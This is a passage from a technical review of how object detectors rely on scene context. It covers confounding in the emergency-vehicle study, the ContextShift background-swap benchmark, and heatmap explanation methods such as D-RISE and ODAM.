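Most of the gain disappears when a person is also in the image, which further weakens the case that buildings help. People may stand in front of the vehicles and cancel the help from buildings. If so, the people set is the fairer comparison, and the share of vehicles found is 10 points higher when buildings are also in view, with an interval from −9 to 29. The samples are too small to show whether buildings help less when people are present or whether the buildings set scored high by luck.

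### What the ordinary set contains

The ordinary set is a random sample, not a set without buildings. Since buildings were common in the training images, many of the ordinary test images probably show them as well. This could make the measured gain too small. Suppose a share q of the ordinary vehicles have a building in view, and the detector finds 83.3% of these, as in the buildings set. If it finds a share r of the remaining vehicles, then

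0.630 = 0.833q + r(1 − q).

If q is 0.5, r is 0.43, so the real gap between images with and without buildings would be 41 points rather than 20. If q is above 0.76, r would have to be negative, which is impossible, so the buildings set would have to be easier for some other reason, or by luck. Counting the ordinary images that show a building would take a few minutes and narrow down the possibilities.

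Vonder Haar and colleagues also do not say where they got the images for the three added sets. If some of the images with buildings were also training images, the detector would probably do better on them whatever was in the background.

They acknowledge that the detector's accuracy was low and expect more training images to raise it, but they consider this unimportant because they compare only relative accuracies. However, the low accuracy affects how widely the result applies. A detector trained on only a few hundred photographs may depend on the scene more than one that has seen enough vehicles to learn their shapes, so the gap could shrink with further training.

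### Confounding

A larger test with a proper building-free set would still not establish whether the buildings caused the difference. A picture of a fire engine outside its station may be a close-up in daylight, while a picture from a country road may show a small vehicle at dusk. The detector could do better on the first picture because the vehicle is large and well lit. Distance, lighting and vehicle size are then confounders, meaning they differ between the two sets and also affect the result.

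Differences in apparent size alone could produce the published counts. Suppose the detector finds 90% of vehicles that appear large in the image and 40% of those that appear small, whether or not buildings are in view. If the ordinary set has 25 large vehicles and 29 small ones, the detector should find about 0.9 × 25 + 0.4 × 29 = 34.1 of them. If the buildings set has 42 large vehicles and 6 small ones, it should find about 0.9 × 42 + 0.4 × 6 = 40.2. Rounded to whole vehicles, these match the 34 and 40 that Vonder Haar and colleagues counted.

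Differences in vehicle size between these sets could plausibly affect the comparison, but nobody has published the sizes. *What is Holding Back Convnets for Detection?* (2015), a study of early neural detectors, found a strong correlation between an object's area in pixels and detection performance, and named area as a confounder in its own comparisons. Matching the class proportions does not control for size, because the same fire engine can fill the image or occupy a corner of it. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022) describes the same problem for pedestrians who are partly hidden. If the images also differ in distance, weather and lighting, a tester cannot tell whether a detector missed a pedestrian only because they were partly hidden.

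### Comparing similar vehicles

A tester who suspects a confounder can compare images within narrow bands of it. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) does this for a score meant to detect partly hidden pedestrians. In its test images, hidden pedestrians are farther from the camera on average (16.9 metres, against 13.2 for visible ones), so the score might have measured only distance. Over all distances, the score ranks a heavily hidden pedestrian above a fully visible one 91% of the time, compared with 62% for ranking by distance alone and 50% for guessing. Within three distance bands, the score stays at 89–93% while distance alone falls to 46–59%, so distance does not explain the score's success.

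Splitting the data into bands leaves few examples in each. The nearest band in that study contains only ten heavily hidden pedestrians. Dividing emergency vehicles into three levels each of size, distance and lighting would spread just 43 images across 27 groups.

Matching works better when there are several confounders. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, applied it to 24,424 pedestrians from a driving simulator. They tested a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes, and computed an IoU for each pedestrian. The simulator builds pedestrians from a fixed set of 3D figures, and the network did worse on some figures than on others. To test whether the figure itself was responsible, the researchers matched each pedestrian in the smaller of two groups with the most similar one in the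 other, judging similarity by distance, visibility, number of pixels, box size and horizontal position. They discarded pairs that were not similar enough and averaged the difference in IoU over the rest.

Before matching, the mean IoU for figure 9 was 0.163 lower than for figure 4. Matching reduced the gap to 0.009, so most of it came from figure 9 appearing in harder positions. For figure 23, matching increased the gap from 0.183 to 0.222. Comparisons with three other figures that the network handled well showed the same pattern. Confounding can therefore create a false weakness or hide part of a real one. Gannamaneni and colleagues left out pedestrians that the network missed entirely, so their results concern how well it outlined pedestrians, not whether it found them.

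A tester could pair each image that shows an emergency vehicle and a building with one that shows the same class of vehicle at a similar size and in similar light, but no building. A simulator records these properties automatically, but for photographs someone has to measure them. Matching also cannot correct for a property that nobody recorded. The tester could avoid having to find a similar vehicle by putting a different background behind the same one, as *ContextShift* (2026) does with objects from COCO.

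Narrowing the interval to ±5 percentage points would require about 570 independent vehicles in each set at the detection rates seen here. Larger samples would not remove confounding, however. If vehicles near buildings also tend to be closer to the camera, using a thousand images would only give a more precise estimate of the combined effect of buildings and distance.

Vonder Haar and colleagues acknowledge that the same detector, fine-tuned again on the same images, might give different accuracies. Repeated training would address this limit. The interval from 4 to 37 points reflects only chance in the choice of test images, for one trained copy. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), which compared how well detectors find people with lighter and darker skin, notes the opposite limit in its own figures, whose spread across training runs does not measure sampling error.

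A careful test therefore measures both sampling error and variation between training runs. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rip currents in videos, estimates sampling error by resampling whole videos at random, because a detector tends to succeed or fail on many frames of the same video together. It also retrains a detector with three random seeds. The detector's F2 score, which combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight, was 0.467 ± 0.040 across the three runs. If several fine-tuned copies of the emergency vehicle detector all did better on the images with buildings, a tester could rule out an accident of one training run, but those images might still be easier for other reasons.

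### Later work by the group

In a later experiment, the group varied the training images rather than the test images. In *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies*, Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues (2024) (the first author's name appears in two spellings) built a structured list of vehicle types and image conditions and used it to find gaps in a training set. They trained three YOLOv8 models on 504 images each, covering the same six classes. One training set was complete, one had no tow trucks and one had no haze. On a special test set, the model with complete training data identified 15 of 16 tow trucks. The model trained without tow trucks identified none, which was to be expected because its training set contained no examples of that label.

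The haze result is more interesting, but the evidence for it is weaker. The model with complete training data was right on 10 of 15 hazy images, and the model trained without haze was right on 6. Both models received the same images, so differences between images cannot explain the gap, but chance could. Even if only four images were classified correctly by one model and not the other, all four would favor the same model one time in eight by chance. The complete training set also contained only 20 hazy images, which may have been too few to teach the model much about haze.

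Vonderhaar, Elvira and Ochoa (2025) returned to the comparison of scenes in *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects*, with two experiments that use mAP instead of accuracy. No other group seems to have taken up the method. mAP also counts false alarms, so a detector that mistakes parts of buildings for fire engines would score lower. But a difference in mAP between two sets of photographs can be confounded in the same way as a difference in accuracy.

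## The same objects on changed backgrounds

A tester can check whether a detector depends on buildings by cutting a fire engine out of a photograph and pasting it first in front of a building and then in front of a hedge. The vehicle has the same size, sharpness and lighting in both images, so these cannot explain a difference in the result, as they could in the emergency-vehicle comparison. This kind of test is called an intervention because the tester changes one thing in the image and holds the rest fixed. But pasting also changes the image in ways that no camera would, such as leaving a hard edge around the vehicle, and the detector may react to that edge rather than to the new background.

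### Pasted elephants and camera traps

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant from one COCO photograph into many positions in a living-room photograph. A version of Faster R-CNN, among the best detectors at the time, missed the elephant in many positions and labelled it a chair in one. In some positions it also stopped finding a cup or a book elsewhere in the room. In a test on 29 images, a pasted object disturbed the detection of the original objects at 20.6% of positions. The figure was 4.5% when the researchers counted only positions where the pasted object covered none of the original ones, so it caused much of the disturbance by covering them. They also warn that pasting creates abrupt edges that may be unlike anything in the training images.

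In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion, instead of pasting objects onto new backgrounds. They trained Faster R-CNN on images of animals from ten sites in the American Southwest. Its mAP was about 77% on new images from the same sites and 70–71% on images from nine other sites. Lighting, camera angle and vegetation also differ between sites, so the background may not account for the whole loss. Networks that only named the species in a photograph did much worse, with an error rate of 19% at familiar sites and 41% at new ones. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) therefore proposed using one general animal detector everywhere and training a new species classifier for each region.

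### How ContextShift alters an image

*ContextShift*, a benchmark from June 2026, applies the pasting method on a much larger scale. It turns the 4,952 COCO validation photographs that contain a labelled object into 131,885 images, of which 107,764 are altered and 24,121 are unaltered copies for comparison.

COCO provides an outline of each labelled object. To move an object, a program cuts it out along its outline, pastes it elsewhere in the same photograph and uses LaMa, a network trained to remove objects from pictures, to fill the hole. LaMa continues the texture of the whole scene across the hole instead of smearing colours inwards from its edges. The program can also turn the object by 45, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or shrink or enlarge it in five steps. It changes only one object per photograph.

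The program skips a photograph if the moved, turned or enlarged object would overlap another labelled object or would not fit in the image. This leaves 1,582 photographs for rotation, 1,376 for enlargement and 1,355 for movement, while shrinking works on all 4,952. The results for different changes therefore come partly from different photographs.

The researchers also replace entire backgrounds. Some of the new backgrounds are a plain colour, a smooth gradient or blurry noise. Others are photographs from Places365, a collection of about 1.8 million images sorted into 365 kinds of scene. The researchers use only photographs without detectable objects, so that any object the detector finds should be one they pasted. To make the join less visible, the program trims about a pixel from the object's edge, softens the new edge, moves the object's brightness at most 15% closer to the background's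 and blurs the object slightly.

The program creates the images with natural backgrounds during the test, so they are not among the 131,885 images. The main test uses 1,079 photographs, each with a single labelled object, and puts each object on 30 backgrounds, making 32,370 images. Generating whole new scenes would give more natural pictures, but it would change the object as well as the background.

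### Measuring how well an object fits a scene

The 30 backgrounds range from scenes where the object is rare to scenes where it is common. The researchers measure this with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For an object o and a scene s,

NPMI(o, s) = log₂[P(o, s) / (P(o) · P(s))] / (−log₂ P(o, s)).

P(o) is the share of all photographs that contain the object, P(s) the share that show the scene, and P(o, s) the share with both. The numerator compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. The denominator scales the result to between −1 (never together) and 1 (always together), with 0 meaning that they occur together as often as chance predicts.

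Suppose that in a collection of 1,000,000 photographs, 5,000 show a pizzeria, 8,000 show a pizza, and 4,000 show both. By chance alone, 5,000 × 8,000/1,000,000 = 40 would show both. The pair is 100 times as common as that, so its NPMI is log₂(100)/(−log₂ 0.004) = 6.64/7.97 = 0.83. If the collection also had 5,000 photographs of Zen gardens and only 10 of them showed a pizza, that pair's NPMI would be −2/16.6 = −0.12. Using counts from Places365, the researchers get 0.87 for pizza and pizzerias and −0.18 for pizza and Zen gardens.

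They obtained those counts by running the detector YOLO-World on Places365. A detector that uses context will find a pizza more easily in a pizzeria, so the measure may already include some of the dependence they want to study. They repeated the calculation with each of the five detectors they tested, and the results correlated with the original values at 0.68 to 0.78, so the detectors broadly agree, but they could share the same bias.

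NPMI also accounts for the kind of scene but not the object's position in it, so a boat pasted into the sky above a harbour has the same value as one on the water.

### Missed objects on natural backgrounds

The researchers tested Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detector YOLO26m, and three detectors related to DETR. They ignored boxes with a confidence below 0.25. In the table, relative AP is the average AP on the new backgrounds divided by the AP on the original photographs. The other columns give changes per image.

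| Detector | Relative AP | Missed objects | False alarms | All boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 0.81 | +90% | −61% | −44% |
| D-FINE | 0.87 | +152% | −33% | −31% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.89 | +227% | −42% | −35% |
| RF-DETR | 0.78 | +184% | −53% | −43% |
| YOLO26m | 0.93 | +159% | −48% | −36% |

All five detectors missed far more objects when the backgrounds changed, but the percentage increase for each depends on how many it missed originally. If a detector's misses rise from 5 to 15 in every 100 objects, that is a 200% increase. A rise from 20 to 38 is only a 90% increase, even though it adds 18 misses rather than 10.

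The fall in false alarms is less informative because the researchers chose backgrounds without detectable objects, which leave little to trigger a false detection. This choice also explains part of the fall in the total number of boxes.

YOLO26m missed about 2.6 times as many objects on the changed backgrounds, but its AP fell by only 7%. AP can hide such a loss because it depends on both missed objects and false alarms. In an extreme example, a detector finds 9 of 10 objects, but its three most confident boxes are false alarms. Its precision is highest after the last box, at 9/12 = 0.75, so its AP is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. If a new background removes the false alarms but makes the detector miss two more objects, its misses rise from one to three, yet its AP rises to 0.7.

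Detectors that lose the same share of their AP can also differ in how much their missed objects increase. In a larger test on all 4,952 photographs, Deformable DETR and RF-DETR both kept 75% of their AP on new backgrounds, but missed objects rose by 27% for Deformable DETR and by 51% for RF-DETR.

The size of the increase depends heavily on which backgrounds the researchers use and how they average the results. For their main figures, they give equal lengths of the NPMI scale equal weight, however few images fall within them. In their later analysis of candidate boxes, the fifth of images with the highest NPMI covers about 60% of the scale, so a small share of the images can dominate such an average.

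The researchers tried two other ways of ordering the backgrounds. When they ordered them by how often the object and scene appear together in COCO captions, missed objects rose by 19% for Faster R-CNN and 23% for RF-DETR but fell by 2–15% for the other three detectors. When they ordered them by similarity in spelling, which has nothing to do with whether an object fits a scene, missed objects rose by 40–126%. The total number of boxes fell by 32–43% across both versions. The researchers conclude that the loss of detections does not depend on the measure of compatibility, which is true of the number of boxes but not of the number of missed objects.

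### Turning, shrinking and moving objects

The next table gives averages over the five detectors for the altered object alone, with the lowest and highest detector in brackets.

| Change to the object | Relative AP | Missed objects (%) | All boxes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned | 0.57 (0.51 to 0.62) | +93.5 (+61.9 to +147.0) | −30.2 (−41.3 to −21.1) |
| Shrunk | 0.81 (0.77 to 0.83) | +106.2 (+41.4 to +168.1) | −18.9 (−27.1 to −12.2) |
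| Moved | 0.94 (0.89 to 1.02) | | −9.3 (−17.7 to −5.7) |
| Enlarged | 1.05 (1.02 to 1.06) | −8.5 (−12.3 to −5.4) | +4.6 (+3.0 to +6.5) |

One cell is empty because the published average lies outside its own published range.

Rotation lowers AP the most. The researchers count it as a change of context, because the object no longer has its usual orientation in the scene. But a bus on its side also has a shape that the detector has rarely seen. The detectors partly recover at 180 degrees, when the bus is upside down but still wide and low, which suggests that its shape matters. A tester could separate the two effects by rotating the whole photograph. If the detector then missed the bus just as often, the orientation of the bus alone would explain the failure.

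Shrinking the object has a similar problem because it removes detail. Moving it is the only one of the four changes that leaves the object itself unchanged, and it reduced AP by only 6% on average.

Artificial backgrounds remove the scenery without altering the objects. On average, detectors missed 13% more objects on plain colours than in the original photographs, 20% more on gradients and 32% more on blurry noise. YOLO26m missed slightly fewer on plain colours. The detectors can therefore find most objects without the scenery. However, these images still include all the labelled objects, and one object can help a detector recognise another, as a plate on a table can with a fork.

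### Typical scenes and missing boxes

AP and recall were highest at intermediate values of NPMI and fell towards both ends. If context simply helped, they would have been highest on the backgrounds where an object is most common. Barnea and Ben-Shahar (2019) had already noted in *Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection* that adding explicit reasoning about context to detectors often brings only modest gains.

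The researchers suggest a different cause for each end of the scale. An unusual background lacks the cues that normally support a detection. A typical background has those cues, but the detector has also learned the size, lighting and position that objects usually have there, and a pasted object often doesn't match. They did not test this explanation directly. A direct test could place each object at a plausible size and position in its typical scenes and check whether the drop at the upper end disappears.

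They also examined what happens to the boxes on missed objects. If the detector still draws a box around the object but gives the box a confidence of 0.2, an engineer can recover the object by lowering the confidence cutoff. If there is no box, changing the cutoff will not help.

To distinguish these cases, the researchers count an object as having a "candidate" if the detector returns a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.01. They then compare the highest confidence before and after the background change, only for objects with a candidate in both images. The table shows the results for five equal groups of images.

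| NPMI of object and background | Change in objects with a candidate | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

On the most unusual backgrounds, more than a fifth of the candidates disappear, while the confidence scores of the rest hardly change. Lowering the confidence cutoff from 0.50 to 0.01 recovers some of the missed objects, but a substantial gap remains. The researchers conclude that the detectors mostly fail to form candidates rather than giving them lower scores.

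However, the confidence column understates any loss of confidence because it leaves out the objects that lost the most. Suppose three objects have boxes with confidences of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.02, and a new background lowers the last to 0.009, so it no longer counts as a candidate. Only confidence has changed, but the number of candidates falls by a third and the average confidence of the remaining two stays the same.

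The full distribution of confidences makes this less of a concern. Most of the confidences that changed fell straight to zero rather than to middling values, so a lower cutoff will not bring back many of the missed objects. It is harder to tell from the output whether the network never formed a box or formed one and gave it almost no confidence. For Faster R-CNN, a tester could find out by checking whether any region proposed in its first stage covers the object.

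The conclusion also fits some changes better than others. Blurry noise reduced candidates by 8.4% and confidence by 6.3%, so both contributed. Rotation reduced candidates by 1.6% and confidence by 1.4%, and neither seems enough to explain why detectors missed almost twice as many of the rotated objects. These averages may include unrotated objects, which would make the effect look smaller.

### Whether the pasting is to blame

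The researchers first checked whether detectors miss pasted objects because the images look artificial. They repeated the test with five blending methods, from raw copy-and-paste to heavy smoothing. The size of the losses varied, but the curves kept the same general shape, so hard edges are unlikely to explain the pattern. This does not rule out faults that all five methods share, such as missing shadows, light from the wrong side or an object of the wrong size for the scene.

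Their second check used the 4,952 unaltered COCO photographs. They used a classifier to assign a kind of scene to each photograph, then gave each labelled object the NPMI for its class and scene. They divided the resulting 36,335 object-scene pairs into five equal groups by NPMI. All five detectors did best in the middle group. In the lowest-NPMI group, AP was 23–35% lower than in the middle group, and detectors missed 29–66% more objects. In the highest-NPMI group, AP was 6–14% lower than in the middle group, and detectors missed 8–23% more objects.

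The drop at both ends therefore also occurs in real photographs, so pasting cannot be its only cause. But the groups in this check contain different objects, so it loses the main advantage of the intervention. Size is again a possible confounder, as with the emergency vehicles, because objects in unusual scenes may more often be small. Matching objects by class and size would help. The check also does not show how much of the 90–227% increase on pasted images comes from context and how much from pasting.

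A simple control would be to cut an object out and paste it back where it was, or onto another photograph of the same place in similar light. Any objects the detector then missed would show the effect of the pasting itself.

Pasting objects onto new backgrounds need not do much harm. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested another detector, a YOLOv9 fine-tuned to find harbour seals in drone images from Glacier Bay in Alaska. The researchers cut the seals out of 44 images and pasted them onto 15 generated backgrounds, including offices and cities. The detector lost its detections in only 42 of the 660 images (6.4%). It failed on nearly a third of the images with a beach background, but on almost none of those with most other backgrounds.

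These researchers also did the reverse, replacing the seals with plausible ice or water. Detections disappeared completely in 36 of the 44 images. Together, the two tests are good evidence that this detector relies mainly on the seals themselves.

The seal result is compatible with *ContextShift* because the detectors had different tasks. The seal detector looked for only one class, and its training images all came from the same region. If those images showed ice or water everywhere, not just around seals, the background could not help the detector locate the seals. A COCO detector has to distinguish 80 classes, and the background can help because a cup is more likely than a giraffe in a kitchen. The seal test was also easier in one respect, since it used only images in which the detector had already found a seal with a confidence of at least 0.40. The detector sometimes labelled clouds or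 studio equipment as seals, so background replacement can expose false alarms as well as missed objects.

### Training on altered images

Training on objects in unusual settings might help a detector that depends too much on context. *ContextShift* retrained YOLO26m on the 118,000 COCO training photographs, once without additions and eight times with about 11,000 altered images added. Each of those eight runs used one kind of alteration, such as natural backgrounds, rotation or blurry noise.

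All eight versions with additions did better than the version without them on 990 unaltered photographs held out from training. AP rose from 0.877 to between 0.888 and 0.904, and missed objects fell by 9–22%. In all nine versions, AP and the number of missed objects per image add up to exactly 1, so the two columns probably show the same measurement rather than two separate gains.

The cause of the gain is also uncertain. Shrinking objects within their own scenes helped slightly more than giving them new natural backgrounds (an AP of 0.903 against 0.899), so the gain may not come from separating objects from their usual scenery. The versions with additions also trained on 9% more images. A fairer comparison would add 11,000 unaltered copies of existing images to the ordinary training set and repeat each training run several times, since retraining alone can change the score.

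Training with an alteration did not always improve detection on images altered in that way. Relative AP on enlarged objects fell from 1.10 to 1.07 after training with enlarged objects. On turned objects, it rose from 0.59 to 0.82 after training with turned objects. On natural backgrounds, it rose only from 0.35 to 0.39 after training with such backgrounds, so most of the loss remained. In the main test, the released YOLO26m had a relative AP of 0.93 on natural backgrounds, which is far higher than either of these figures. The difference suggests that the two tests were set up differently, and their figures should not be compared directly.

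The researchers also report that training with natural backgrounds carries over best to other alterations, with a gain of 11.3 percentage points in relative AP. However, the two averages behind that gain cover different tests. The ordinary version's average includes all five alterations, among them natural backgrounds, where it did worst. The retrained version's average leaves natural backgrounds out. On the four alterations they share, the ordinary version averages 0.872 and the retrained version 0.880, a gain of less than one percentage point.

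Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* that training a network to ignore the background discards useful evidence and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. They studied classifiers, which name the main object in an image without having to draw a box around it. The retrained versions of YOLO26m did not lose accuracy on ordinary photographs, but more than 90% of their training images were unaltered.

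To keep both sources of evidence, Janouskova and colleagues propose classifying the whole image and a close crop of the object separately. They then choose the answer with the higher confidence, after weighting each confidence by how likely the region is to contain an object. In one example, the answer is "plug" from the crop, with 46% confidence, and "car" from the whole image, with 80%, and the method correctly chooses "car". In another, it correctly chooses "apple", the answer from the crop with 99% confidence, over "tennis ball", the answer from the whole image with 89%.

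This method helps only if a detector has already found the object, because it uses the detector's box to crop the image. If the detector misses the object because of an unusual background, the method falls back on the whole image, so it would not recover the object.

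## Heatmaps made by hiding parts of the image

Pasting an object onto a new background tests one hypothesis at a time about what a detector relies on, and the tester must already have that hypothesis. Someone without a hypothesis can instead hide random parts of a photograph, run the detector again and record which parts changed the output when hidden. The result is a heatmap of the regions that contributed to one output. Like pasting, hiding is an intervention that produces images no camera would take.

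### Why a method for classifiers is not enough

The technique comes from work on classifiers. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply a photograph by thousands of random masks, each of which keeps some regions and blacks out the rest. They run the classifier on every masked photograph and note the probability it gives to one class. The importance of a pixel is the average probability over the masks that keep it:

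S(pixel) = E[f(image × mask) | the mask keeps the pixel].

In one photograph of several sheep, the classifier also reported a cow, and the heatmap for "cow" pointed to a black sheep.

A classifier returns one probability per class, so the tester knows which number to watch. A detector returns a list of boxes, and their positions, classes and confidences can all change when a mask hides part of the image. Suppose a mask covers half of car A in the street image. The detector might now draw a narrower box on the visible half, add a "truck" in the same place, and leave its box on car B unchanged. The highest confidence for "car" would hardly fall, because car B still has 0.90, and the first box on the list would now be the one on car B. The tester therefore needs a rule for matching a new box to the old one and measuring how much of the old detection is left.

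### D-RISE step by step

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, supply such a rule. Their method, D-RISE, uses only the detector's inputs and outputs, so it also works on a detector whose weights are secret. It has six steps:

1. Fill a grid of 16 by 16 cells with ones and zeros, each with probability 0.5. Enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image and crop it at a random offset. Make 5,000 such masks.
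2. Choose the detection to explain and record its box and class.
3. Multiply the image by each mask and run the detector on the result.
4. Compute how similar each candidate box is to the chosen detection.
5. Use the highest similarity as the weight of that mask.
6. Multiply every mask by its weight and add them all up. The sum is the heatmap.

The similarity between the chosen detection t and a candidate j is a product of three factors:

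s(t, j) = IoU(Lₜ, Lⱼ) × (Pₜ · Pⱼ)/(‖Pₜ‖ ‖Pⱼ‖) × Oⱼ.

L is the box, P the list of class probabilities and O the objectness score. The middle factor is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they have the same proportions and 0 if they have no class in common. Because the formula multiplies the factors, one low factor makes the overall similarity low.

For the half-hidden car A, suppose one candidate has an IoU of 0.8 with the original box, an objectness of 0.7, and class probabilities of 0.6 for "car" and 0.3 for "truck". The cosine is 0.6/√(0.6² + 0.3²) = 0.89, so the similarity is 0.8 × 0.89 × 0.7 = 0.50. The box on car B certainly contains a car, but its IoU with the box on car A is only 0.1, so its similarity is below 0.1. The mask gets a weight of 0.50, the higher of the two similarities.

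The researchers leave out the last factor for Faster R-CNN, whose final boxes have no comparable objectness score. Leaving it out matters for other detectors without an objectness score, such as YOLOv8, because the cosine similarity depends only on the proportions between class scores. If a mask cut all the class scores of a box to a tenth, the similarity would stay the same, although the detector would probably no longer report the object. A tester would have to add the confidence as a factor to capture this drop.

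The same method can help explain why a detector missed an object. A tester enters the object's labelled box in place of a detection, and the heatmap shows which regions bring the detector's candidates closest to that box. Petsiuk and colleagues did this for a backpack that their detector had missed, and the heatmap highlighted its straps. They suggest that the detector had learned to use the straps but lost the backpack at a later stage, such as non-maximum suppression. If the heatmap had highlighted nothing relevant, the detector might never have learned the necessary features. The heatmap alone does not confirm either explanation, but an engineer could switch off non-maximum suppression to check whether it had removed the backpack.

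### An example with three regions

Suppose an image has only three regions, a vehicle, a road and the sky, and D-RISE uses four masks.

| Regions kept | Similarity to the original detection |
|---|---|
| Vehicle and road | 0.9 |
| Vehicle | 0.5 |
| Road | 0.1 |
| Sky | 0 |

The vehicle's score is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, the road's is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, and the sky's is 0. The road gets 71% as much heat as the vehicle, mostly from the mask that keeps both visible. The mask that keeps the road without the vehicle adds only 0.1, so the heat on the road does not mean that the detector reports vehicles on empty roads.

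Three regions allow eight masks, and random sampling would produce all of them. If the sky makes no difference, the other four similarities are 0.9 for keeping everything, 0.5 for vehicle and sky, 0.1 for road and sky, and 0 for keeping nothing. The scores are now 2.8 for the vehicle, 2.0 for the road and 1.5 for the sky. The sky's score is more than half the vehicle's, even though the sky makes no difference to the detector, because half the masks that keep the sky also keep the vehicle.

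Each region appears in four of the eight masks, and the average similarity over those four is 0.70 for the vehicle, 0.50 for the road and 0.375 for the sky. The average over all eight masks is also 0.375. A region that makes no difference, like the sky, therefore gets the overall average rather than zero, so a score is meaningful only relative to that average. A tester can remove this offset by taking the average similarity when a region is kept and subtracting the average when it is hidden, which gives 0.65 for the vehicle, 0.25 for the road and 0 for the sky.

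With thousands of random masks on a real photograph, the scores of irrelevant regions also vary by chance, causing speckles in the heatmap. Finer masks can outline small objects better, but Petsiuk and colleagues report that a 30 by 30 grid produces more speckles unless the number of masks also increases.

### What D-RISE showed about context

Petsiuk and colleagues applied D-RISE to YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, both trained on COCO. The heatmaps often extended beyond the bounding box. For example, ski poles contributed to detecting skis, and a tap contributed to detecting the sink below it. When a detector labelled a television as a microwave, the heatmap highlighted the surroundings. The heatmaps were also uneven inside the boxes, with higher values on a cat's face than on its body and a peak on a laptop's Apple logo.

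The researchers looked for general patterns by cropping the heatmaps around each detection, resizing them to a common size and averaging them by class. The average for "sink" was hot above the box. They then realised that the COCO labels leave the tap out of the sink's box, although a tap is nearly always present. For "person", the upper body was hottest, and for "giraffe", the heat covered the whole animal.

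These heatmaps can't be checked against the right answer for an ordinary detector, because nobody knows what it relies on. The researchers therefore trained a YOLOv3 with a shortcut they had planted. In every training image with a fire hydrant, they put a blue dot on the top left corner of the hydrant's box, and they marked stop signs with a yellow dot on the top right corner. On ordinary test images without dots, the detector's AP fell by 11% for hydrants and 13% for stop signs, relative to its normal level, while AP for other classes did not fall. The detector had learned to use the dots but could still find most of these objects without them.

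When the researchers moved the blue dot away from a hydrant, the detector reported a second hydrant on the background, and the heatmap for that detection highlighted the dot. In another image, the detector correctly found a red stop sign but also labelled a blue sign below it as a stop sign. The heatmaps highlighted the yellow dot for the false alarm and the red sign for the correct detection. The average heatmaps for both classes had a hot spot at the corner where the dot had been during training, so an engineer who didn't already know about the problem could have noticed it.

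In one less clear example, the detector labelled a real hydrant as a bottle when the researchers moved the dot. A caption in the paper attributes this error to the dot, but the main text attributes it to the top of the hydrant looking like a bottle top. If the researchers who planted the shortcut can read the same heatmap in two ways, an engineer looking for an unknown shortcut will find heatmaps harder to interpret.

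The test is still good evidence that D-RISE can find a shortcut that is small, brightly coloured and always in the same place. A road under a car is larger and varies more, so random masks rarely hide all of it at once.

### Gradients for one detection: ODAM

*Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) sorts explanation methods for detectors by their mechanism. The main groups are methods that alter the image, use gradients, pass scores backwards through the network, or build graphs. Researchers usually compare the resulting heatmaps by insertion and deletion. Insertion starts from a blank image and restores the regions from hottest to coolest. The score is the detector's average output along the way, and higher is better. Deletion removes regions from the full image in the same order, and a lower score is better.

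Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, replace the thousands of masked images with gradients. A gradient is the amount by which an output changes per small change in one of the network's intermediate numbers. Their heatmap is

H = ReLU(Σₖ Φ(∂Y/∂Aₖ) ∘ Aₖ),

where Aₖ is the k-th feature map, Y is one output for one detection, Φ smooths the gradients over neighbouring cells, and ∘ multiplies cell by cell. Y can be the confidence or a single edge of the box, so a tester can see separately what determined the class and what determined the left edge.

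Grad-CAM, an older method for classifiers, averages each feature's gradient over the whole map, then multiplies the feature's values by that average. Suppose two people stand side by side and a feature has the value 5 on each of them. The gradient of the left person's confidence is 0.4 on the left person and 0 on the right person. Grad-CAM averages these to 0.2 and gives both people a heat of 1. Without smoothing, ODAM gives the left person 2 and the right person 0.

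On the FCOS detector, an ODAM heatmap takes about 2 milliseconds, while D-RISE with 5,000 masks takes about three minutes per image. Zhao and Chan report an insertion score of 50.3 for ODAM and 43.4 for D-RISE, with nearly equal deletion scores (72.7 and 73.4). On COCO, 73% of ODAM's heat lies inside the object's box, compared with 17% for D-RISE. Part of that difference may come from the offset shown in the three-region example, since D-RISE gives even useless regions some heat.

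D-RISE does much worse on CrowdHuman, a set of crowd photographs with only one class. The hottest point of its heatmap lies inside the right person's box in 1.5% of cases, compared with 95.5% for ODAM. Zhao and Chan explain that class probabilities carry little information when there are few classes. With a single class, the cosine factor is 1 for every box, so D-RISE can compare boxes only by their overlap.

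ODAM needs access to the network. It also relies on gradients, which describe the effect of a very small change, whereas removing a road is a large one. If a confidence has levelled off near 1, its gradients can be close to zero even for features that it depends on. Zhao and Chan also note that separating neighbouring objects conflicts with showing context, because a heatmap that separates them cleanly has little heat outside each object.

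### Regions that work together: VX-CODE

In the three-region example, the vehicle and the road together give 0.9, which is 0.3 more than the sum of their separate scores. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, call this surplus an interaction and argue that methods which score each region by itself miss it. Their method, VX-CODE, starts with a blank image and at each step adds the patch that most raises the similarity when combined with the patches already added. In the example, it adds the vehicle (0.5), then the road (0.9), then the sky.

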